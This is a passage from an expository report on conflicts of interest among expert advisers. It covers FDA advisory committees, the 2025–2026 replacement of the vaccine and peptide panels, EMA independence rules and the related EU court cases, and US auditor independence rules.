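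These figures are weaker evidence that money changes minds than the odds ratios might suggest. The FDA does not screen public speakers for conflicts as it does committee members, and companies can help favourable speakers to attend. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. A patient who did well in a drug trial would probably praise the drug whoever paid for her ticket. The sponsor's money gets her to the meeting, while patients who did badly may stay at home. The same could happen on any panel whose experts a company helps to choose, even if each of them is sincere.

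Unlike public speakers, patient and consumer representatives sit on the committee and generally vote. Few of them have consulting fees or shares to declare, but many help run advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced these links for 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They counted a link only if the representative was actively involved with a group in the year of the meeting and a drug company gave the group money that year.

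At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative had a link to an industry-funded group. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The rate varied widely between committees. On the committee for nervous system drugs, the consumer representative had such a link at 89 percent of meetings.

Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common these links are but did not test whether they affect votes. The representatives often did not disclose the links at the meetings. The FDA treats active participation in a group funded by the sponsor as an appearance issue, so it does not publish any authorisation. The agency itself may not always know of the link. The section of its disclosure form that covers such relationships is headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 percent of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups.

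### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure is the most common response to conflicts of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found it in virtually every policy they considered, from medicine to accounting. It is cheap, and listeners who know about a tie are supposed to give the advice less weight.

In experiments, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. People who learned of an adviser's conflict generally did not discount the advice enough, and advisers who disclosed a conflict could give more biased advice than those who did not. The paper attributed the second problem partly to moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to pursue their own interests after warning people of the conflict. It also gave a strategic reason, which is that advisers who expect their advice to be discounted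 can exaggerate to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only if the client discounts the advice by more than the adviser inflates it in response. Suppose an adviser's estimates are normally 10 too high and her client accepts them as they are. After disclosing her conflict, she raises them by another 15, and the client takes off 10. The client's estimate is now 15 too high instead of 10. If the client had taken off 20, the error would have fallen to 5.

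Later experiments give mixed results on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge studies in which feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm. They doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best where the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A physician who has consulted for a drug company usually believes her own advice, and her listeners get no such warning. Cain also worked on the original experiments, so he was defending his own findings, but the objection is reasonable.

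Advisers' concern for their reputation may reduce some of the bias that disclosure is meant to reduce. In an experiment described in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with a reputation to protect told clients what jars of coins were worth, and had an interest in talking up one jar. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make the conflict worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

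An FDA committee differs from these experiments in ways that should make disclosure safer. Its advisers speak in front of other specialists who can contradict them, and the agency's own scientists have reviewed the same data. An adviser also can't exaggerate a yes-or-no vote, though she can overstate her case in the discussion before it. But feedback is slow, because a drug's rarer side effects may take years to appear, and an adviser who was wrong may never face consequences.

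In January 2002 the FDA began to require details of advisers' conflicts at meetings on specific products, including the type of tie, its value and whether it was to the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found in the agency's records that at least 94 percent of disclosures afterwards included each of these details. But the rule did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that gave it fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. The rate of conflicts hardly changed. The researchers did not compare votes before and after the rule, so their study does not show whether fuller disclosure made advisers more or less biased.

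## Two US health panels replaced in 2025 and 2026

Waiver and disclosure rules apply to individual advisers, but twice in 2025 and 2026, US health officials replaced a whole panel. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed the government's vaccine advisers, citing their ties to drug companies. A year later, the FDA's panel on custom-made medicines met with new members, several of whom made their living from the kind of product under review.

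### Kennedy's case against the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Its recommendations have more direct legal effects than an FDA committee's vote. They determine which vaccines private insurers and Medicaid must cover and which the government buys for low-income children, as government lawyers stressed in their *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

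On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. In a newspaper article quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Radical Transparency or Spin?*, he recalled that a House of Representatives investigation in 2000 had found weak enforcement of the committee's conflict rules, and argued that the conflicts had persisted and that most members had "received substantial funding from pharmaceutical companies". In a statement reported by California Insider, he said the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He had also claimed that 97 percent of members had conflicts, but that figure came from the 2000 investigation and concerned a single vaccine.

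Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, calculated the share of members with a reported conflict at 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The yearly average fell from 42.8 percent to 5.0 percent. From 2016 it averaged 6.2 percent, or less than one member per meeting on a committee with about 14 voters. Research funding was the most common type of conflict. Fewer than 1 percent of members had conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares. The researchers were unlikely to be defending the drug industry, since Kanter had found the link between exclusive ties and FDA votes, and Lurie ran a consumer group.

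Kennedy's description therefore fits the committee of 2000 much better than the one he dismissed. The figures rely on members' disclosures and would miss any tie a member left out. But the figures may also be too high, because members sometimes reported ties that the government did not count as conflicts. Kanter gave the USC Schaeffer Center the example of company support for general research on insurance coverage of vaccines. Kennedy may have meant a wider range of ties, such as old research grants, which are hard to avoid for anyone who runs vaccine trials.

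Only one of the 17 dismissed advisers had reported a potential conflict of interest, according to Think Global Health (2025). She specialized in children's infectious diseases and had conducted vaccine trials, and she had recused herself from discussions and decisions on vaccines related to her research.

### The replacements

Kennedy announced the first new members two days after the dismissals and added others until February 2026. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the appointments in court under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they perform. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, US District Judge Brian Murphy (2026) ruled on 16 March that the groups would probably win. He wrote that only six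 of the 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines.

Even that count was generous, because Murphy assumed the two newest members were qualified without examining their records. He judged only four of the other 13 qualified. He found no relevant expertise in six: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. The remaining three had some relevant experience, but in his view not enough. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025. Robert Malone had worked on mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s. Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist, had 115 publications and long experience researching tuberculosis and other infectious diseases.

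The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and expertise from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. This argument has some force in Stein's case, since an epidemiologist can assess much of the evidence on a vaccine without having published on vaccines. Murphy also acknowledged that he had little evidence beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, and that fuller evidence might show more expertise. But while a few outsiders can check the reasoning of a committee of specialists, a committee made up mostly of outsiders may have too few people who know which questions to ask.

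The CDC normally took about two years to select a member. It sought candidates from 30 partner organisations and many other contacts, collected recommendation letters and forms on conflicts and ethics, and had a steering committee review each applicant. Murphy estimated that choosing the first replacements took less than four months, even if the search began when Kennedy took office. Officials contacted a limited number of candidates and published no call for nominations.

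The medical groups also objected that most of the new members shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views. Financial screening would not have settled this objection, because such views are an intellectual commitment rather than a financial tie. Kennedy's supporters could answer that vaccine specialists are committed too, having built careers on the products they assess. The more serious worry is that an official who chooses advisers for their conclusions learns nothing from their advice. The Act also guards against inappropriate influence by the person who appoints the members, but Murphy did not rule on that point because he had already found the committee unbalanced.

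### A committee that could not meet

The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In June 2025 they voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September they voted to replace the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions between patients and clinicians. In December they voted 8 to 3 for individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

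The CDC adopted these recommendations. In January 2026 it also revised the entire childhood schedule without consulting ACIP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). The number of routine childhood vaccinations fell from 17 to 11.

Murphy suspended the three votes and the January schedule, and blocked 13 of the 15 appointments. The government appealed only against the block on appointments. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that some of the appeal judges doubted the block at a hearing on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed or justified it. The block covered all 13 members whose records Murphy had examined, including the four whose experience he seemed to accept.

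The block left the country's vaccine committee with too few members to issue recommendations, including on that winter's flu shots, and the committee had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing. The government said it could not simply appoint replacements, because the court might block them too. The medical groups' lawyer argued that keeping the appointees off the panel protected public health.

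### Peptide sellers on an FDA panel

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Wellness clinics and websites sell unapproved ones to people who want to build muscle, heal injuries or look younger, despite little evidence that they work. Many of the injectable products come from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines that patients cannot get from ordinary manufacturers. These pharmacies may use an ingredient only if it is part of an approved drug, meets a recognised published standard or appears on an FDA list. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises the FDA on what to put on that list.

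Earlier versions of the committee were mostly academics, from universities including Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, and voted against a series of peptides as too risky. The group the FDA announced for July 2026 included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). Haleem Mohammed's clinics in Florida sold peptide injections. Gabriel Alizaidy charged $500 for consultations on peptides and hormones, and promoted BPC-157, one of the seven peptides under review, on social media. Bobby Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator, was a pharmacist in his family's compounding business.

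About a week before the meeting, FDA staff raised questions about possible significant commercial conflicts among the new members, according to MedEsthetics' *FDA Raises Conflict of Interest Questions on Peptide Advisory Panel* (2026), which cited The Washington Post. Members with peptide businesses would normally have needed waivers to take part, but the article, published before the meeting, mentions none.

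The FDA's scientific reviewers recommended against all seven peptides, mainly because clinical data were lacking and the substances were poorly characterised. The panel backed six of them in close votes on 23 and 24 July, as the law firm Mintz's *FDA's Advisory Committee Votes on Peptides* (2026) recounts. On the first day it endorsed BPC-157, KPV, TB-500 and MOTS-c. Snow, Palmer and Bass (2026), in *The PEPTIDE-L Wave Rolls On!*, give the counts for the second day:

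| Peptide | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emideltide | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Epitalon | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Semax | 8 | 5 | 1 |

These totals don't show how the members with peptide businesses voted. If more than six of them took part, at least one did not support emideltide. But the margins were small enough that recusals could have changed the results. If four of the members who supported epitalon and semax had recused themselves, epitalon would have lost 4 to 3 and semax 5 to 4. In the older studies of FDA committees, removing advisers with ties rarely changed a result.

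A rule against exclusive ties would not have helped here, because no company was sponsoring these peptides. The industry had withdrawn all its nominations before the meeting, and clinics and pharmacies that compete for the same customers could all gain from a legal supply.

### What practitioners know

The argument for seating practitioners is that they have seen how patients use these products. The FDA's criteria for the list include an ingredient's historical use in compounded medicines, as well as its chemistry, safety and evidence of effectiveness. Several members who voted for epitalon said they were applying these criteria, not the stricter standards for approving a new drug. Many supporters argued that patients were already injecting peptides from a grey market of imported research chemicals, and that licensed pharmacies would be safer.

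An academic panel might well give too little weight to the grey market, because its harms don't appear in clinical trials of the drug. However, the grey-market argument may fail in court. Mintz points out that market demand is not one of the criteria for the list, so opponents could challenge an FDA decision that relied on it. Mintz also warns that legal sales would remove companies' incentive to run proper trials.

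Practitioners' experience is also weaker evidence of safety than they may think. Compounding pharmacies of this kind don't have to report side effects to the FDA, and a clinic may never hear from a patient who was harmed and went elsewhere. Prescribers may not even know which substance their patients took. FDA staff told the panel that the name TB-500 covers products whose amino acid sequences and molecular weights vary by vendor. Joshua Mailman, the panel's patient representative, added that without a common dose or method of administration, the resulting data were unsuitable for a normal drug approval.

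The FDA could have obtained much of this knowledge by inviting peptide sellers as guest speakers, without giving them a vote. It must still propose a rule and consider public comments before it adds anything to the list. Mintz expects another meeting in February 2027, on five more peptides.

### The ban on industry employees and the search for new members

In April 2025 the FDA had announced a policy that seemed to take the opposite approach. Commissioner Martin Makary said that employees of companies the agency regulates, such as drug makers, would no longer serve as official committee members where the law allowed the agency to remove them. He called their membership a "cozy relationship" that concerned many Americans. The policy allowed rare exceptions where only a company employee had the necessary expertise.

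The industry representatives on these committees had no vote, so removing them could not directly change a result. Makary's supporters could reply that a member can influence colleagues without voting, and that the public may distrust a panel that includes a drug company employee. But the representatives openly advocated for industry, and company employees could still attend meetings and present their views.

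Makary's policy probably did not cover the owners of peptide clinics, because it concerned employees of companies regulated by the FDA, and the FDA leaves medical practice and most oversight of compounding pharmacies to the states. The policy could therefore exclude a drug company's scientist who had no vote but allow a clinic owner whose income depended on the product under review. The criminal law on conflicts applies to clinic owners too, but the official who appoints an adviser can also grant her a waiver, so an administration that wants a particular adviser can justify one by deciding that it needs her expertise.

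The FDA also held "expert panels" in 2025 outside the advisory committee law, so officials could choose participants more freely. They did not have to meet the balance requirement that Murphy enforced against Kennedy.

On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide search for scientific members and consumer representatives to fill vacancies across its committees. Candidates for the scientific seats must show expertise relevant to a committee and be able to interpret complex scientific information. An open call is the kind of outreach that Murphy found lacking in the vaccine appointments, but the agency still chooses among those who apply. Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas said he wanted people with "real-world experience" and "fresh perspectives", a description broad enough that it could fit either a hospital specialist or the owner of a peptide clinic.

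## European drug regulation: advice without a vote

An FDA committee can hear a drug company's consultant as a guest speaker without giving her a vote. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, uses a similar role where the FDA might grant a waiver. After two court cases, the EMA became stricter about who may join a panel's discussion.

A company that wants to sell a new drug throughout the EU generally applies to the EMA. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, most of whose members are nominated by national governments, writes an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, then makes the decision. The committee can put questions to a scientific advisory group, a panel of specialists in one field such as cancer or psychiatry. After a negative opinion, the company can request a re-examination and ask the committee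 to consult such a group. Both court cases concerned advice given during a re-examination.

### Which ties allow which roles

The European Medicines Agency (2024) accepts that industry ties contribute to an expert's knowledge. Its policy, in force since 1 May 2025, restricts ties that could affect the expert's impartiality or could reasonably appear to.

Each expert files a declaration of interests every year, and the agency's system automatically assigns it one of three levels: direct interests, indirect interests or none. Direct interests include jobs, consulting, shares, personal fees and patents. Indirect interests include running a company's trial at a hospital, company funding for the expert's institution, and a close relative's direct interests. Staff then decide what the expert may do, based on the type of tie, how recent it is and the proposed role. The table shows the rules for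 an ordinary committee member with a tie to a drug company.

| Tie | Current | Ended within the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| Job, or general consulting | Cannot serve | Cannot work on that company's drugs |
| Consulting on a particular drug | Cannot serve | Cannot work on that drug |
| Shares or personal fees | Cannot serve | No restriction |
| Running a company's trial | Cannot work on that drug or others for the same condition | Cannot work on that drug |
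| Company grant to her institution for her work | No restriction | No restriction |
| Close relative's direct interest | Cannot work on that company's drugs | No restriction |

Other roles have different limits. A committee chair may not have worked or consulted for a drug company, or run a trial for one, in the past three years. A rapporteur, the member who leads the assessment of a drug, also faces stricter rules than other members. Advisory groups are slightly more open. A consultant on one drug can join if she stays out of any work on that drug or others for the same condition.

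The restrictions depend on the type of tie, not its size. A member with a few hundred euros in a drug company's shares cannot serve, though diversified funds are allowed. A member whose research is funded by the same company through her university can take part fully, unless she is developing a drug under an agreement with the company. Yet the grant may matter far more to her career than the shares do to the other member's savings. The time limits are easier to defend, because a shareholder who sells has no further stake in the share price, while a consultant may hope to be hired again.

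The EMA publishes the declarations with the experts' CVs, whereas the FDA keeps its disclosure forms confidential. The EMA also compares the declarations with the CVs. According to the agency's annual report on independence, *2025* (2026), staff checked the declarations of 934 new experts that year and found errors in 46. In 15 of these, the expert had left out a recent job, consultancy or trial that appeared in the CV. The EMA checks more than FDA officials told GAO they did, but its comparison cannot catch a fee that an expert leaves out of both documents.

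### A hospital treated as a drug company

The first case concerned Aplidin, a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. The EMA's committee recommended refusal in 2017, and the manufacturer, Pharma Mar, asked for a re-examination. An advisory group of eleven experts and two patient representatives met in March 2018. The committee again recommended refusal, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug.

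Two professors in the group worked for the same large university hospital. One chaired the meeting. The other consulted on a competing myeloma drug and was running trials of two more. The hospital also housed a cell therapy centre that made drugs for pharmaceutical companies, including the drug the second professor consulted on.

In October 2020 the General Court of the European Union, the EU's lower court, annulled the refusal. Its *Judgment of the General Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2020) relied on a clause in the EMA's policy that treated anyone controlling a pharmaceutical company as a pharmaceutical company too. The cell therapy centre met the definition of a pharmaceutical company and the hospital appeared to control it, so both professors counted as pharmaceutical company employees, although neither had declared any work at the centre.

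The General Court held that the advisory group had to be impartial because its opinion could influence the outcome, even though nobody was bound to follow it. The court rejected the Commission's argument that any bias would not matter, since the group took no part in the committee's deliberations and its members did not vote.

Germany and Estonia appealed, and the higher court overturned the ruling in June 2023. The figures they presented, which appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023), show how far the lower court's reading would have reached:

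| Hospital | Staff | Staff making drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Tartu University Hospital, the only one in Estonia | 4,656 | 4 |
| Charité, Berlin, the largest in Germany | 20,900 | 100 at most |

The first ruling would have disqualified every doctor at Estonia's only university hospital because it had a four-person unit making drugs in Tartu. The EMA told the court that such units are common, because some treatments spoil quickly or must be made from a patient's own cells. University and hospital staff are also the most important part of the agency's network of experts.

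These figures count all employees, most of whom the EMA would never consult, so they do not measure how many experts it would have lost. As a rough guide, 15 of the 64 people on its human medicines committee at the end of 2025 had declared only an affiliation with a research organisation, such as a university or hospital, according to the European Medicines Agency. The first ruling would have threatened the place of any of those 15 whose employer controlled a manufacturing unit.

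The Court of Justice held that a university hospital is a research organisation, even if it controls a unit that counts as a drug company. The EMA must exclude people who work for that unit or collaborate with it, but not the rest of the hospital's staff. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the second professor's work on competing drugs should have disqualified him.

### The investigator of a rival drug

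That question came up again in March 2024, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. The French company D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. During the re-examination, the committee consulted a temporary group of experts. One was the principal investigator of a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for the same condition. A second was a consultant for the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen.

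The General Court had found no conflict of interest. It reasoned that the drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for those who wanted to stop. The Court of Justice found this too narrow, because a doctor might switch a patient from one drug to the other as the patient's symptoms or goals changed. It also held that a current investigator or consultant for a rival drug could not sit on the group, since the company behind that drug could gain commercially if the Commission refused Hopveus.

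A company challenging such a decision need only show that the expert's position raises a legitimate doubt, not prove that he was biased or changed anyone's mind. The Commission and the EMA had argued that one member's bias would be diluted because the group reached its conclusions collectively. The court replied that any member may have considerable influence on a confidential discussion, and that outsiders cannot find out how much. The EMA may weigh impartiality against the need for expertise, but it may not weaken its safeguards simply to have more experts to choose from.

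The court assumed that a rival's investigator might favour refusal. In Lurie's FDA data, however, advisers with ties to a competitor were more likely to support the sponsor's drug. Those data cover all kinds of ties, so they are weak evidence about someone running a trial of one of very few alternatives. The European rule also rules out balancing experts tied to rival companies against each other.

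The court set aside the lower court's judgment because of the conflict of interest, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus for a different reason. The EMA's guidelines promised that the committee would consult the standing advisory group for the relevant field if the company asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had asked for the psychiatry group, but the committee convened a temporary group instead. A standing group has permanent members from different schools of thought, and the committee can add specialists for particular questions. Using a standing group also makes it harder for officials to pick a panel for each drug to get a particular answer.

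### What changed after the rulings

The *D & A Pharma* judgment affected other drugs almost at once. Alzheimer Europe reported that the EMA annulled its neurology group's advice on the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which the group had given three days before the judgment. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024* revoked the European Commission's refusal of Aplidin because one of the experts had helped develop a rival drug.

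The EMA then reassessed Aplidin and again recommended refusal. According to its notice, *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Aplidin (plitidepsin)* (2025), a study of 255 patients found that the drug delayed the disease's progression by only about a month and caused more severe side effects than the comparison treatment. Pharma Mar withdrew its application in July 2025, seven years after the original refusal. The second recommendation suggests that the conflict of interest did not decide the first, though the agency knew its earlier answer when it reassessed the drug. The conflict still led to years of litigation and a second review.

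The new policy also abolished a role that came close to advice without a vote. Under the 2016 rules, the principal investigator of a drug under review could join an advisory group's discussion of it but had to leave before the final deliberations and the vote. Investigators must now stay out of the discussion too, for that drug and any other drug for the same condition.

Critics worry that the stricter approach will leave too few experts. According to a legal commentary on Lexis+, it is likely to cause difficulties with rare diseases, where most of the few qualified specialists do trial or advisory work for industry. Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports a similar warning from the drug industry's European federation. EFA (2025), a patient organisation, fears that the rules will exclude patients who have advised companies on what patients need.

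According to the European Medicines Agency, only four members had interests incompatible with membership under the new policy, and all four gave them up to stay. But the rules mostly exclude experts from particular cases rather than from membership, and this count omits those exclusions. Like the FDA's recusal figures, it also omits specialists who never applied.

### Witnesses and invited specialists

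If only a few people have the necessary knowledge and their ties rule them out, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can call one of them as an expert witness. She gives written or oral evidence but does not join the panel. Under the EMA's policy, she can attend only the part of the meeting at which the company is present, and the company can question her. She takes no part in the panel's discussion, deliberations or conclusions. Unlike an expert witness in a lawsuit, she is invited by the body that needs her advice.

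The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gives experts with conflicts a larger role. It convenes working groups of scientists to judge what causes cancer and how to prevent it. Experts who have knowledge the group needs but also a conflict of interest can take part as "invited specialists". They can contribute to the discussion, but they don't write the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. According to a participant list from IARC's handbooks on cancer prevention, invited specialists also did not chair that meeting or any of its subgroups. IARC reviews experts' interests before it formally invites them and again when the meeting opens, and it publishes significant conflicts.

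The two roles differ most when the panel deliberates. An invited specialist can correct a colleague who misreads a study. An EMA witness has already left, so the panel must have asked the right questions while she was there. Her absence also prevents her from arguing for a conclusion in private.

Most FDA advisers who answered a 2024 survey preferred something closer to IARC's approach. The consulting firm 3D Communications sent ten questions to 1,654 current and former committee members, and 414 (25 percent) replied. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports that 67 percent wanted experts with conflicts to take part without a vote, 23 percent wanted to let them vote, and 10 percent wanted to exclude them.

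The majority is large, but three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. 3D Communications also prepares drug companies for these meetings, so its clients might benefit if more experts with industry ties took part. The survey suggests that many experienced advisers miss the knowledge of colleagues with conflicts of interest, but it did not test whether those colleagues would sway the vote.

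### Influence without a vote

An expert who speaks well and knows more than anyone else in the room may not need a vote to influence the decision. If she persuades three members, she has affected more votes than the one she could have cast herself. But some influence is intended, because the panel invited her so that its members could learn from her.

The earlier example can show how much influence is too much. Three generalists with independent mistakes had an expected squared error of 33.3, and the specialist with a tie had one of 52. Suppose each generalist now hears the specialist and moves a fraction *w* of the way from her own estimate towards the specialist's. If the specialist's random mistakes are independent of theirs, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

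*(1 − w)² × 33.3 + w² × 52*.

| Weight on the specialist (*w*) | Panel's expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (nobody listens) | 33.3 |
| 0.25 (the same as an equal vote on a panel of four) | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 |
| 0.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 (everyone defers to her) | 52 |

Listening to the specialist helps the panel as long as her views count for less than about 78 percent of the result. Taking away her vote does nothing to keep her influence below that level. The limit also depends on her bias. If she leaned 15 in the company's favour instead of 6, the panel would do slightly worse than if it had ignored her, even if her views counted for only 25 percent.

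Panel members who know little about a subject most need a specialist's help, but they are also the most likely to defer to her completely. A panel therefore needs at least a few members who can challenge her. The EMA lets the company question a witness, which helps if she works for a rival, because the company has a strong incentive to expose her mistakes. It helps much less if she consults for the company, which has no interest in correcting an error in its favour.

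Researchers lack direct evidence on how much non-voting experts sway a panel. The Court of Justice inferred the danger from how such groups work and did not measure it. FDA meetings would be easier to study because they are public. Researchers could compare members' stated views before and after a guest speaker with a conflict of interest gave evidence. The European Medicines Agency plans to monitor its use of expert witnesses and its access to expertise, and to report on both in its next annual review.

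## Auditor independence with four large firms

A drug regulator that cannot find an expert without ties can hear an expert with ties as a witness and leave the decision to others. Investors in a public company don't have that option. The law requires the company to have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts every year, and the company hires and pays that firm. Most of the largest companies can choose only from the Big Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Company auditing is therefore the most acute case of concentrated expertise, because the few firms able to do the work are paid by the companies they judge.

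In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that an auditor's "public watchdog" role demands "total independence from the client at all times" (quoted by the journalist Francine McKenna in The Dig's *Auditor independence*). To that end, the rules on auditor independence limit the auditor's financial, employment and business ties to the client, but they leave the largest tie, the audit fee, in place.

### How few firms do most of the work

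The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee auditors, had 1,489 registered firms in March 2025. The table, from the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), groups them by how many issuers (companies and funds that sell securities to the public) they had audited in the past year.

| Issuers audited | US firms | Foreign firms |
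|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 5 | 0 |
| 101–500 | 7 | 0 |
| 1–100 | 192 | 215 |
| None | 458 | 612 |

The five firms in the top row audit companies that make up about 98 percent of the value of the US stock market. A small company can choose from hundreds of auditors, but a multinational needs one that can check its business in every country where it operates. Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, said in June 2026 that such companies have no choice but to use the larger firms (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*).

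### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. In 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a major accounting fraud. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited both companies and also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Critics argued that a firm with so much consulting income at stake would hesitate to challenge its client's managers. Andersen soon collapsed, which left four large firms.

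Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and restricted the services auditors could sell to their clients. Some of the restrictions dated from 2000, when the SEC adopted rules on auditors' investments, jobs and consulting work in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Those rules took effect in February 2001, but the limits on valuation and internal audit work had a transition period until August 2002, according to FTI Consulting's *SEC Independence Releases*.

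### What Rule 2-01 forbids

The main US rule, Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, begins with a general test. An auditor is not independent if she is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she is not. The test therefore covers both conflicts of interest and appearance issues, which the FDA handles through separate procedures.

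To apply the test, the SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, or makes the auditor check her own work or act as the client's manager, employee or advocate. Specific bans cover the most common cases.

An accounting firm may not own any shares in a client, and neither may the people who work on the audit or could influence it, or their immediate families. An auditor who inherits such shares has 30 days to sell them. An auditor may keep a mortgage from a bank she audits if she took it out before joining the audit, but she may not owe the bank more than $10,000 in consumer debt. The client may not invest in the accounting firm either.

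Members of the audit team face a cooling-off period before they can take a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, such as chief financial officer. The period is one year, counted back from the start of work on the current audit, so the actual wait can be longer. Suppose a company files its 2025 annual report on 20 February 2026. Work on the 2026 audit officially starts the next day, so in September 2026 the company cannot hire anyone for such a job who was on the audit team after 20 February 2025. An auditor who left the team in June 2025 would still be ineligible 15 months later. If the company hired her anyway, her old firm would lose its independence and could not sign the audit.

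People who move from a company to its accounting firm face no fixed waiting period, but they must stay out of the audit of any period in which they worked for the company. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and keeps former drug company employees away from their old company's drugs for three years.

Rule 2-01 also restricts what an auditor can sell to a client. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, actuarial work, running the internal audit, making management decisions and recruiting executives. Most of them would leave the auditor checking figures her own firm had produced. The SEC allows several of them if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not have to check the results. It also generally allows ordinary tax advice.

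Auditors also may not do business with a client, except to provide professional services or make ordinary purchases. An audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client other services.

### Who enforces the rules

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, a company's managers often chose its auditor. Now the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, makes that choice. The SEC's 2003 rules, *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, also require the committee to approve every service from the auditor in advance. The company still pays the auditor, but managers, who have the most reason to hide problems, no longer control the money.

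The 2003 rules also limit how long one person can work on an audit. The lead partner and the partner who reviews her work must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Certain other partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two. The firm itself can keep the client indefinitely, which Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

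After audits are completed, PCAOB inspectors review a sample of them, visiting firms that audit more than 100 issuers every year and most others every three years. Among audits chosen at random for the 2024 inspections, 19 percent had a serious deficiency, meaning the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct, and an auditor can miss evidence because she is overworked or inexperienced, not only because she wants to please a client. But the rate shows that complying with independence rules does not guarantee a sound audit.

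### A company with one auditor left

The bans on services apply only to a firm's audit clients, as FTI Consulting notes, so a company can buy the same services from the other three large firms. Suppose a multinational uses Firm A as its auditor. It hires Firm B to design its accounting software and Firm C to run its internal audit. Both contracts are legal. If the multinational then has to replace Firm A, its earlier purchases determine who can bid:

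| Ties to the other three firms | Firms that can take over the audit |
|---|---|
| None | B, C and D |
| B designs the accounting software | C and D |
| C also runs the internal audit | D |
| D also sells products jointly with the company | None |

With only Firm D available, the multinational has little power to bargain over the fee or reject a weak audit team. It could end Firm B's contract so that Firm B can compete for the audit, but Firm B would then be auditing figures produced by software it had designed. The company would have to plan the change well ahead, because the ban covers both the period under audit and the time when the auditor does the work.

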